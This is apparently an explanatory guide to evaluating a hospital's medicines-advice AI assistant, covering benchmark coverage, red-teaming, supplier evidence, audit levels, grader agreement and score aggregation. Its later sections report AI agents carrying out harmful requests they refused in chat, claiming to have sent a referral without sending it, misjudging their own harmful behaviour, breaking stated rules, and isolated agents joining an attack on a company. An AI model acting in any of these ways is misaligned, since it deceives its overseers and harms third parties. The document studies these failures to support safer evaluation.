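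In 143 benchmarks (68%), the model gets one message and gives one reply, but a patient at the hospital may mention kidney disease in one message and ask about a dose four messages later. Only 79 benchmarks (38%) base their definitions on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard.

These percentages are approximate. Yu and colleagues added benchmarks until new ones revealed no new patterns. They judged that this had happened after 160, then continued to 210 as a check. This method is good for finding which kinds of problem exist, but not for estimating how common each one is. One author coded each benchmark and another checked the coding, and the team describes the counts as indicative of trends. Still, only a very large error would turn 170 out of 210 into a minority.

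### Weighting failures by how often they arise

A failure rate on a test says how often the system fails when someone asks the test's questions. Patients ask other questions, in other proportions. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction for tests in which the right response to a harmful request is to refuse it:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real requests that fall into the category. The paper applies the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, using refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalences from *WildChat* (2024), a collection of over a million logs of people using a free ChatGPT service.

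The table in the main text of their paper has the refusal rates and the results for violence and sexual content the wrong way round. Its prevalences match WildChat, and the appendix has both categories right. Recalculated from the appendix, the figures are:

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Expected harmful requests answered, per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |
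| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |

On the benchmark, the model fails about 1.3 times as often on sexual content as on violence. When the results are weighted by how often users ask for each, the ratio rises to nearly ten, because users ask for sexual content much more often.

The same calculation can change the hospital's priorities. Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous answer in one out of 100 conversations about methotrexate and one out of 1,000 conversations with patients whose kidneys work poorly. On a test with equal numbers of each, methotrexate looks ten times worse. But if there are 100 methotrexate conversations a year and 10,000 with kidney patients, the hospital should expect one dangerous answer a year about methotrexate and ten to kidney patients. The dangerous answers to kidney patients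 alone would be five times the limit.

The result is only as accurate as the prevalence estimate, and an estimate borrowed from another setting can be badly wrong. *WildChat* warns that its users came largely from the IT community and that an anonymous service may attract people with something to hide. *ShareChat* (2025), a newer collection drawn from several chatbots, found toxic content in 2.9% of user messages, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. The hospital could not learn from either collection how many of its patients have kidney disease. It would do better to count the questions to its own pharmacy helpline.

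Weighting by prevalence also leaves out severity. Yu and colleagues account for it in a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, which weights failures by how serious each situation is and by how many teenagers probably use each product. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times larger for the OpenAI model. Most of that gap must come from the assumed audience, which was 59% of users for OpenAI's product and 3% for Anthropic's. A health ministry might care about this total, but a school choosing between the two products should care more about what happens in each conversation.

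Some critics doubt that such calculations suit AI. Yu and colleagues cite Dobbe, who argues that AI failures come from interactions between people, institutions and technology rather than from parts that break at random. Yu and colleagues reply that the same is true of nuclear power and aviation, where engineers use the estimates to compare orders of magnitude and then add safety margins. Their reply seems right for the kidney example, where a tenfold difference is enough for the pharmacists to decide where to start. The estimates would be too rough to justify telling patients that the rate is exactly one in 100,000.

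### Why a list cannot show its own completeness

All of this depends on the list of hazards. Reviewers can check that every listed hazard has an item, but a hazard that nobody thought of has no item either, so coverage still comes out at 100%. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* reports this kind of full coverage, with all 15 hazards connected to at least one unsafe action and all 156 unsafe actions leading to a requirement. The paper explains that the chain is "closed by construction". The software creates one requirement for each unsafe action that applies, so the second total was almost guaranteed.

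A careful method helps, but it does not guarantee high confidence that no significant risk has been missed. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that such confidence is impossible without a careful method, which may well be true.

Two teams of staff at a British hospital trust separately used FMEA, a standard method, to list what could go wrong with two antibiotics they used at work, vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, later compared the lists with the trust's own incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents over three years, nine were of types that neither team had listed. Seven of those nine were omitted doses, the most common failure in the reports.

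The overlap between two lists gives a rough idea of how much is missing. The second team found 17 of the first team's 50 failures, or 34%. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its own 50 failures are 34% of the total:

estimated total = 50 × 50 / 17 ≈ 147

Together the teams listed 83 different failures, which would leave about 64 that neither found. This estimate comes from capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count fish and software engineers use to estimate the number of faults in documents. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that the method needs three counts: the faults that only the first inspector found (33 here), those that only the second found (33), and those that both found (17).

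Two lists are a weak basis for this estimate, though. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for a suitable estimate. The method also assumes that inspectors search independently. The omitted doses suggest that these two teams shared a blind spot, and when people tend to find and miss the same things, the estimate comes out too low. For both reasons, it is safer to treat 64 as a warning than as an accurate count.

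The easiest way to find hazards missing from the medicines assistant's list is to compare it with sources written by other people. The hospital could start with its incident reports, although staff do not report everything. Complaints, calls to the pharmacy helpline and a second team's list would also help. If half of last year's serious dosing incidents have no match on the list, the hospital should keep looking for hazards before it scores anything.

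### What open-ended searching adds

Past incident reports will not contain mistakes that only a chatbot makes. To find those, someone has to use the assistant and try to make it go wrong, without a script, which AI developers call red-teaming. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a fixed set of questions is useful for comparing systems, but red-teaming should also turn up failures that are not in the set. The paper therefore measures how far each confirmed failure is from its starting examples and from publicly known attacks.

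*STAR* (2024) points out that testers left to search freely gravitate towards faults that are familiar or easy to exploit, so many find the same ones and other areas go unexplored. Adding testers is expensive and may not fix this. The hospital could instead give each tester a different combination of drug and patient, such as blood thinners for someone who has just had a tooth out, and let them improvise from there.

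Machines can search much more widely. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), one language model wrote questions for another and uncovered tens of thousands of failures, but the paper does not claim that the method will find every critical one. Newer tools can hold whole conversations with the system under test, and their results depend on how the tester sets them up. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes giving one such tool, Petri, a codebase and transcripts of the target model's earlier behaviour. Neither had a strong effect that carried over from one situation to another. If such a search finds nothing, the hospital should at least ask what the supplier tried.

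Searchers also need a way to decide when to stop. *STADS* (2018), which treats software faults like species in a forest, uses an estimator developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of fault is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests so far. Suppose the pharmacists hold 1,000 exploratory conversations and find 14 kinds of dangerous answer, five of which came up only once. The chance that the next conversation will reveal a new kind is about 5 in 1,000, so they have good reason to continue, since they can expect to find one in roughly 200 more conversations.

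If all 14 kinds had come up repeatedly, the estimate would be close to zero, but it would cover only faults that this way of searching can find. Pharmacists who type in complete sentences may never see the mistake the assistant makes when a patient misspells a drug's name. The figure of 5 in 1,000 is also not comparable with the limit of one in 100,000, because the testers are looking for faults and most patients are not.

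Each new kind of dangerous answer goes onto the list of hazards and gets its own items. The pharmacists can then add the conversation that revealed it to the fixed test, to check whether the next release makes the same mistake.

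## Checking the evidence behind each answer

The hospital can now send its items to the supplier, which will answer yes to most of them. Before the pharmacists score anything, they need to know what each yes is based on, which could be a sales manager's guess or a year of records from another hospital.

The supplier should produce most of the evidence, since it has the test results and wants the contract. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, says that AI companies in general should have to prove that their systems perform as claimed, and keep proving it throughout the life of the system. The hospital still has to check the evidence, because wanting the contract also gives the supplier a reason to answer yes to the checklist's questions.

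### What can stand behind a yes

One of the hospital's items covers whether the assistant refers a patient to a pharmacist before giving a dose, in conversations that call for a referral. The table lists five things the supplier could base a yes on, usually from weakest to strongest. The rates are invented. The last column shows the probability that the system is acceptable after a yes, assuming it was 50% before.

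| Evidence behind the yes | Acceptable systems that get a yes | Unacceptable systems that get a yes | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion: the supplier says so | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 54% |
| Document: the supplier sends its procedure and its own test report | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 61% |
| Demonstration: the supplier shows the pharmacists some referrals on a screen | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 70% |
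| Independent test: the pharmacists run conversations that the supplier has never seen | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 90% |
| Outcome data: another hospital shares its records of what the assistant told patients | 95% | 5% | 19 | 95% |

Acceptable systems pass equally often in every row, so the evidence gets stronger only because fewer unacceptable systems pass. The numbers are made up, but there is reason to expect this pattern. The supplier of a bad system can say yes without any effort. Writing a convincing document takes some work, and a demonstration requires at least a few conversations that go well. In an independent test, the supplier can't choose the conversations.

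A longer questionnaire does not make up for weak evidence. It would take 14 assertions to outweigh one independent test if each assertion carried new information. But the same person at the supplier probably fills in the whole form, and if that person tends to say yes, the fourteenth "yes" adds almost nothing to the first. A "no" is stronger evidence than a "yes", since suppliers seldom invent weaknesses in their own products.

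People can also sincerely assert something that is wrong. METR, which evaluates AI models, reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents in a security test at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on an outside company.

The ranking has exceptions. A supplier's document can be better evidence than a demonstration if it contains the transcripts of all 5,000 test conversations and the pharmacists can pick which ones to read. An independent test is weak evidence if the testers used last year's release or asked only about paracetamol. Outcome data covers real patients, which no test does, but a new product has none. Outcome data also depends on someone having looked for harm. If the other hospital only counted complaints, and its patients did not know where to complain, a low count is weak evidence of safety.

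Next to each yes, the reviewer should write down what kind of evidence supports it, who produced that evidence and which release it concerns. An item supported only by an assertion can stay on the form, but the hospital should not treat it as checked. The pharmacists should insist on an independent test for any hazard that could put someone in intensive care, though a document may be enough for a minor one.

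### What auditors take on trust

Outside auditors also rely on the company for some of their information, so whoever commissions an audit is still partly relying on the company's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. At each higher level, auditors see more of the evidence themselves and take less on trust.

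| Level | What the auditors take on trust | Access they need | Feasibility, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Most of what the company tells them | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents; interviews with key staff | Possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | That the areas they sample are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving them | Partial access to the inner workings of the main systems; safety cases, decision records and past incidents; interviews across departments | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
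| AAL-3, high assurance | That the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Full access to all models and the authority to examine any system or decision, over several years | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Very little, chiefly that nobody is using an evasion technique unknown to experts | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and inspections at short notice | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

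An AAL-1 audit usually lasts a few weeks to a few months. The auditors might report that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They can find dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documentation, but they cannot tell whether the staff do what the documents describe.

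At AAL-2, the auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests, which can expose a company that reported only its favourable results. They also interview staff about how the company makes decisions in practice and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This is roughly the move from documents to independent tests in the hospital's table, although the auditors will still miss problems in areas they did not sample.

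The two highest levels are for cases where the company might cheat. AAL-3 auditors would follow major decisions as they happen, and someone other than the company would have to pay them. AAL-4 is meant to detect deliberate deception even by a well-resourced company, and Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. They describe AAL-3 as at least very difficult today and AAL-4 as infeasible. For now, they want every developer of such systems to meet at least AAL-1, and the few leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon.

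These audits are too expensive for any hospital to buy one just to check a single medicines assistant. They are loosely estimated to cost $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for higher levels.

An assurance level describes how confident the auditors are in their conclusions, which may be that a company's safeguards are poor. "Audited to AAL-2" on a procurement slide therefore does not show what the auditors found.

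The audit may also be right about the part it covered but misleading about the rest, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A company's best-known product may be well controlled while its staff use a riskier version internally. Or an engineer may relax a filter or connect a new tool after the auditors have left, without changing the model. The hospital could easily make this mistake because it adds its own instructions and medicines database to the supplier's model. Even an excellent audit of the model would not show what the assistant will tell a patient with kidney disease.

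Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and stand to gain influence if audits become routine. The timetable for the upper levels depends on investment that may not come. But a buyer can use the most useful part of the scale for free by asking whoever reviewed a product which of the supplier's statements they accepted without checking.

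### New York City makes scored audits compulsory

New York City's Local Law 144 is an example of a government requiring audits with published scores. It covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion, for example by ranking applicants. Employers cannot use such a tool without a bias audit and the required notices, according to the *AEDT FAQ* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. An independent auditor must examine the tool every year, and the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

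The audit's main score is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.70. By a long-standing convention in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.70, keep using the tool and fully comply with this law, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

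*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that five months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators looked for posted audits and notices from 391 employers, searching as a job applicant would. They found audits for 18 employers (5%) and notices for 13 (3%).

The study shows why nobody outside the other 95% of employers can tell whether they were breaking the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they do any of these, and two companies could use identical software while only one needed an audit. An employer with no posted audit might not use such software, might never have heard of the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have received a bad result and decided not to publish it. The study calls this "null compliance",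 meaning that the public can't tell from a missing audit whether the employer has complied.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but an employer with a poor ratio also has a good reason not to publish it. Publishing could invite a discrimination lawsuit that costs more than the fine, which is at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. The public audits could therefore look equally reassuring whether the market is fair or unfair. This is mainly a problem for judging hiring software in general. A good result from a sound audit is still evidence about the particular tool audited.

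It is hard to know whether an audit was sound because, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, the rules do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. In some circumstances the auditor is allowed to use data from other employers' use of the tool, so the ratio a company posts may describe those employers' applicants.

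The city could have compensated for this by checking the audits carefully. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises an audit of the city's enforcement that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The department had reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential cases. According to the Comptroller, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

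These figures allow a rough estimate of how often a review passes cases it should have stopped, a rate buyers and regulators rarely get to see. If the 17 problems were all genuine, each concerned a different company, and the department's single finding was one of them, then the department passed all 15 sound cases and 16 of the 17 faulty ones. A pass would then have a likelihood ratio of 1 / (16/17), or about 1.06, which is weaker than the invented 1.2 for a supplier's word. Some of the 17 may turn out not to be violations, in which case the department did better.

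The department also relied on complaints to find violations. *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints to the department at the time of publication, but this may not mean that applicants were content. When the Comptroller's auditors later called the city's 311 helpline about problems with hiring software, 75% of their calls were misrouted and never reached the department.

The department has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly and, where appropriate, to go beyond reading documents by interviewing employers and asking them to demonstrate their tools. The law's duties were unchanged as of August 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Nobody can yet say whether the law has reduced discrimination, and *Null Compliance* argues that the public record cannot settle this because it doesn't show which employers use these tools.

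### Answers from the AI system itself

Putting the checklist items to the assistant shows what it says it would do, which may differ from what it does. The shortcut is tempting because the assistant can answer a thousand questions in an afternoon for very little money. If a pharmacist asked, "If a patient on blood thinners wanted to double a missed dose, would you refer them to us?", the assistant would almost certainly say yes.

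Researchers often test language models in a similar way. They describe a situation in a few lines, ask the model what it would do or what would be right, and treat the answers as a measure of its safety or ethics. One item casts the model as a babysitter who must choose between exposing the child to a potentially lethal substance and keeping the child safe, a choice that most dangerous models would probably also get right.

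Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers are a poor guide to what an agent does. An agent here is a language model inside a "scaffold", software that feeds it information, stores memories and turns its output into actions such as sending an email. To get from the answers to the agent's safety, one has to assume that the model's replies carry over to its behaviour inside a scaffold, and that its behaviour carries over from one real situation to another. The paper concentrates on the first assumption, and finds four differences that make it doubtful:

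- The agent gets different inputs. A questionnaire might state plainly that the company will replace the model tomorrow and that the model could secretly copy itself. An agent at work would have to pick out the news from an email that arrived among lunch plans and a fire safety policy.
- It has different outputs. The questionnaire offers a couple of options, while the agent can combine small and harmless-looking steps into a plan nobody listed.
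- It keeps interacting with its surroundings and adjusting to what happens, whereas a questionnaire usually ends after one reply.
- Its scaffold changes how it processes information, for instance by prompting it to plan or by supplying notes from earlier sessions.

Some of the evidence for this is indirect. Language models often change their answers when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning, so at least some of their predictions about themselves must be wrong. In one study the paper cites, a scaffold raised a model's success rate on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. Scaffolds can therefore change behaviour a great deal, but being better at puzzles does not make a model less safe. The paper's most relevant evidence is that, when acting as agents, models often carry out harmful requests they usually refuse in a chat.

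Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their case is preliminary. They call the assumption an open empirical question and say it is still unclear how much models and agents generally differ. They also concede that a well-designed questionnaire may be valid for risks that arise only in chat.

Other work makes their case stronger. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to compare what five models refused in conversation with what they did when they had tools. In the worst cases, models went ahead with 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found that models sometimes refused a request and attempted it in the same interaction. When the instructions encouraged tool use, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times and attempted the forbidden action anyway in 211 of those cases (79%). Instructions that stressed safety reduced the mismatch but did not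 remove it. The 66% and 79% figures are the most extreme results, and other models and instructions produced smaller gaps.

A model may also be poor at predicting its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how 12 model set-ups behaved in nine evaluations, for example how often they abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back. They then asked each one to predict its own rates in different situations. The correlation between the predicted and measured rates was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

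Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" worked at least as well (0.28). The average measured behaviour of other models predicted their behaviour much better (0.53). On this evidence, the hospital might learn more about its assistant from tests of rival products than from interviewing it. The models' errors also tended to be in their own favour. For harmful behaviour, they gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

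In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) found that language models' answers about themselves hardly matched how human raters judged their behaviour, with a correlation of 0.09. Wordiness was a partial exception, at 0.40. Many earlier studies gave models personality tests written for people, and those questions may have been a poor fit. Contreras instead asked about things language models do, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers nobody asked for.

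The best evidence for asking models how they will behave comes from *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 11 models about specific behaviour before testing it, such as how carefully the models intended to play a card game with risky choices. When the questions and the test were in the same conversation, the correlation between answers and behaviour averaged 0.40 across three of the four tasks, about as high as in people. On the fourth, which measured implicit bias, models that stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes gave more stereotyped answers.

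In separate conversations, the link between words and behaviour did not hold for most models, and it disappeared for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user. Separate conversations are the more realistic test for the hospital, since patients won't paste in the pharmacists' questionnaire before they start. The positive result may mean only that a model tends to act in line with what it has just written.

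*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents stated their commitment to a set of rules and then came under pressure to break them. All three models expressed strong or absolute commitment in every run, but they broke the rules in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model. Because the assurance was the same whether or not a violation followed, its likelihood ratio was 1, meaning it gave no evidence about whether the agent would follow the rules. The paper suggests that more specific questions, such as asking the agent to recall the relevant policy, might work better, but nobody had tested this.

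Someone who still wants to use a questionnaire could test it, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest, on models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. If a model trained to recommend dangerous doses got a clean result on the pharmacists' questions, the pharmacists would know to stop using them.

There is seldom a reason to ask the medicines assistant to predict its answer, because typing in the patient's question and reading the actual answer takes about the same effort. Habits are worth checking this way too. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*, found that models' descriptions of how they usually work, including when they ask the user questions, matched their most common behaviour on only about half of 23 points. A pharmacist who wants to know whether the assistant asks about kidney disease before giving a dose should look at the transcripts.

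Even the transcripts cannot show whether a referral was sent, because the assistant may write "I have passed your question to a pharmacist" without sending anything. The pharmacists need to count the referrals that arrive in their own queue.

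## Scoring the answers and adding the scores up

Two pharmacists reading the same transcript may disagree about whether the assistant's answer was safe. If this happens often, the assistant's score depends on who marked it. Even when the marks are sound, the rule for adding them up can produce a high total despite a dangerous failure.

### How much agreement is luck

Suppose two reviewers each mark the same 100 items:

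| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 85 | 6 | 91 |
| A fails | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

They agree on 88 of the 100 items, which sounds reassuring. But each of them passes 91% of items, so they would agree on most items even if neither had read any. Two people handing out passes at random at that rate would both pass 0.91 × 0.91 = 82.8% of the items and both fail 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.8%, so luck alone would produce 83.6% agreement. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, is the share of the remaining 16.4% that the reviewers achieved:

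kappa = (0.880 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.27

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. These reviewers agree mostly on items with nothing wrong. When one of them fails an item, the other also fails it in only three cases out of nine.

A low kappa doesn't prove that the reviewers are careless. Suppose each of them marks 6.4% of items wrongly, independently of the other. If three of the 100 items are really bad, they will produce roughly the table above. If 50 are bad, the same reviewers will both pass about 44, both fail about 44 and again split on 12. Their agreement is still 88%, but the kappa is 0.76. A single "fail" is less trustworthy when bad items are rare. With only three bad items, about two out of three failures that each reviewer records are mistakes. A review should therefore publish the whole table, because neither the percentage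 nor the kappa is enough by itself.

Studies with more than two reviewers often use Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 and 0 mean the same as they do for kappa. For marks out of five, many researchers use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the people marking them.

### How far experts agree about AI answers

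Published figures for agreement between raters range from good to very poor, even within mental health. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) studied 90 simulated conversations in which language models played users, some of them suicidal, talking to general-purpose chatbots. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot checked for suicidal thoughts and whether it guided the user to human help. Their alpha was 0.77, and all three gave the same rating about 75% of the time. But when two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale.

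Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, got a very different result. Three psychiatrists marked 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health, scoring each out of five on eight qualities. The ICC ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the qualities, and researchers usually want at least 0.40. For "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", meaning how clearly an answer explains the limits of an AI, alpha was −0.20, so the psychiatrists agreed less than they would have by chance.

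In interviews, the psychiatrists described different standards for boundaries, which explains the negative figure. One gave a high mark only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, and this psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 a 2. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Of the 170 answers that this psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave 163 a 2.

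Both psychiatrists applied a clear standard consistently, and they could not have learned whose standard was right from more practice with the form. Averaging their marks gives a 3, which neither of them thinks is correct. The people running a review have to settle this kind of question before marking starts. If they decide that a chatbot must remind users that it is an AI, the item becomes a yes-or-no question that two reviewers will almost always answer the same way.

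Jafari and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they stress that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm. In their own figures, disagreement was marginally higher for answers about hallucinations, and on average it was only 0.14 of a point higher for suicide than for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) on the five-point scale. Agreement was poor on all eight qualities, which seems more worrying.

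Several things could explain the gap between the two studies. The clinicians in the suicide study filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts. They also trained together and got feedback after each batch of 30 conversations. All six worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the form, so they may share habits that clinicians elsewhere do not. Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose psychiatrists with different specialities and approaches, gave them one 90-minute training session, and asked for broader judgements of qualities such as empathy. The ICC is also low when the answers are all about equally good, because the raters then have few real differences to agree on.

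A study of dangerous scientific advice gives cleaner evidence that specific questions help, because the same people answered both specific and general ones. In *SciHazard*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked three doctoral candidates to rate AI answers to 173 hazardous questions. Agreement (alpha) was 0.57 for a single overall harm score, 0.81 for how far someone could carry out the instructions, and 0.77 for how much the answer added to what is already public. The raters could agree on each part, but they disagreed about how much each should count toward overall harm.

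The researchers then added the two ratings together, and alpha for the combined score was 0.83. That high figure does not show that the formula is right, because reviewers who use the same formula can agree even if it is bad. This formula gives a workable recipe that anyone can find online the same score as a new idea that nobody could carry out.

### Automated graders

Expert marking is slow. Each answer in the *SciHazard* study took an expert almost an hour and a half to mark, not counting any checking. Automated graders can mark thousands of answers overnight, and on well-specified tasks they agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. Wu and colleagues found a kappa of 0.78 between physicians on the labels the grader assigns in their medical test, and the grader agreed with the physicians at least as closely. In the suicide study, the alpha between one grader and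 the clinicians' majority rating was 0.81. A majority is easier to agree with than an individual, because it smooths out occasional strange ratings. When Bentley and colleagues counted the grader as another rater, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as for the clinicians alone.

Overall agreement does not show how many dangerous answers a grader misses. The four graders in the suicide study caught between 77% and 85% of the cases that clinicians judged to have a high potential for harm, so they missed roughly one in five. Bentley and colleagues call this detection rate moderate and warn against treating their test as a comprehensive certification.

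Sometimes researchers have too few dangerous answers to measure how well a grader catches them. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), a grader gave the same rating as physicians on 178 of 200 AI treatment plans, or 89%. Only one plan had a major deviation from recommended care, and the grader caught it. It recognised 73% of the moderate deviations and 62% of the minor ones. The 89% may be too high, because the physicians saw an earlier version of the grader's rating before they gave their own. The researchers also adjusted the grader's instructions using the same 200 plans on which they measured its agreement.

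False alarms become a problem when dangerous answers are rare. If one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, and a grader wrongly flags one safe conversation in 1,000, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every dangerous conversation. Someone has to read the flagged conversations, and also a sample of the others to find out what the grader misses.

Using several graders helps less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four graders, each from a different company, with two clinicians. On the 31 items where all four graders called the AI's response appropriate, the more lenient clinician agreed 84% of the time and the stricter one 74%. The sample is small, but if the graders had erred independently, their unanimous verdicts would almost never have been wrong.

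How good a grader looks also depends on whose marks it has to match. One of the four graders had a kappa of 0.26 with the stricter clinician and 0.40 with the other. *ClinConsensus* (2026) found a smaller gap with far more data. Over the same 82,500 decisions, its grader scored 0.78 against one group of physicians and 0.74 against another, on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives passes and fails equal weight.

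A grader can become "as good as a clinician" because clinicians agree less with each other. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compared how marking criteria written by clinicians and by language models ranked the outputs of a clinical AI system. In the first four experiments, the median correlation was 0.47 to 0.57 between two clinicians' rankings and 0.34 to 0.44 between a clinician's and a language model's. In the last three, the language models matched or slightly outdid the clinicians. Their correlation with clinicians had risen a little, to between 0.42 and 0.46, but the correlation between clinicians had fallen further, to between 0.38 and 0.43.

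Graders do worst when someone is trying to trick the system they are marking. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked them against 6,442 human-verified answers and found that they were, on average, only slightly better than a coin toss in such tests. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) gave the same answers to seven safety graders, and the group's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.23. A supplier's claim that attacks succeed 5% of the time therefore means little unless the supplier also names the grader and reports how often humans agreed with it.

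These grading errors have no standard correction because they go in different directions. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the graders counted too many attacks as successful, which makes a system look less safe than it is. The unanimous medical graders, by contrast, were too generous.

Detailed criteria help AI graders, as they help people. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses separate criteria for each question in a safety test. They list the harms an answer might cause and the things that should not count against it, such as a neutral explanation of a concept. On 236 answers that humans had also marked, the best grader's agreement with the humans rose from 87% with general instructions to 95% with the detailed criteria. That grader had written the criteria, which may have given it an advantage, but two other models also improved, from 81% to 89% and from 85% to 90%.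 Kappa between pairs of graders ranged from 0.56 to 0.77 with general instructions and was at least 0.83 with the detailed criteria.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) points the same way on severity. Two graders without written criteria agreed on 66% of cases, but their kappa was only 0.18. Two graders with criteria reached a kappa of 0.66, though they were a different pair of models, so the criteria may not explain all of the difference. The paper is mainly about graders being better at checking what an answer contains than at noticing what it leaves out. This weakness matters a great deal in medicine, where most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found were omissions.

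### Averages, weights and minimum rules

Suppose reviewers give a medicines assistant 95 for documentation, 90 for privacy, 85 for clarity and 20 for the safety of its doses. The average is 72.5. If the pass mark is 70, the assistant passes despite its dangerous doses, because its other scores raise the average.

A natural response is to give doses more weight. The other three marks average 90, so if doses have weight *w*, the total is

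90 × (1 − *w*) + 20 × *w* = 90 − 70*w*

This falls below 70 when *w* is more than 2/7, or about 29%. The assistant passes with equal weights of 25% but fails if doses have a weight of 30%. Reviewers could easily justify such a small change in either direction, so they should fix the weights before anyone sees the marks.

Giving doses a larger weight does not remove the problem either. Even if doses counted for half the total, an assistant with 55 for doses and 90 for everything else would get 72.5. Any average lets a good mark on one item compensate for a bad one on another. That is sensible when a buyer compares convenience, since faster replies can make up for an ugly screen, but not when a buyer compares safety, since a good complaints procedure does not make a tenfold overdose less dangerous.

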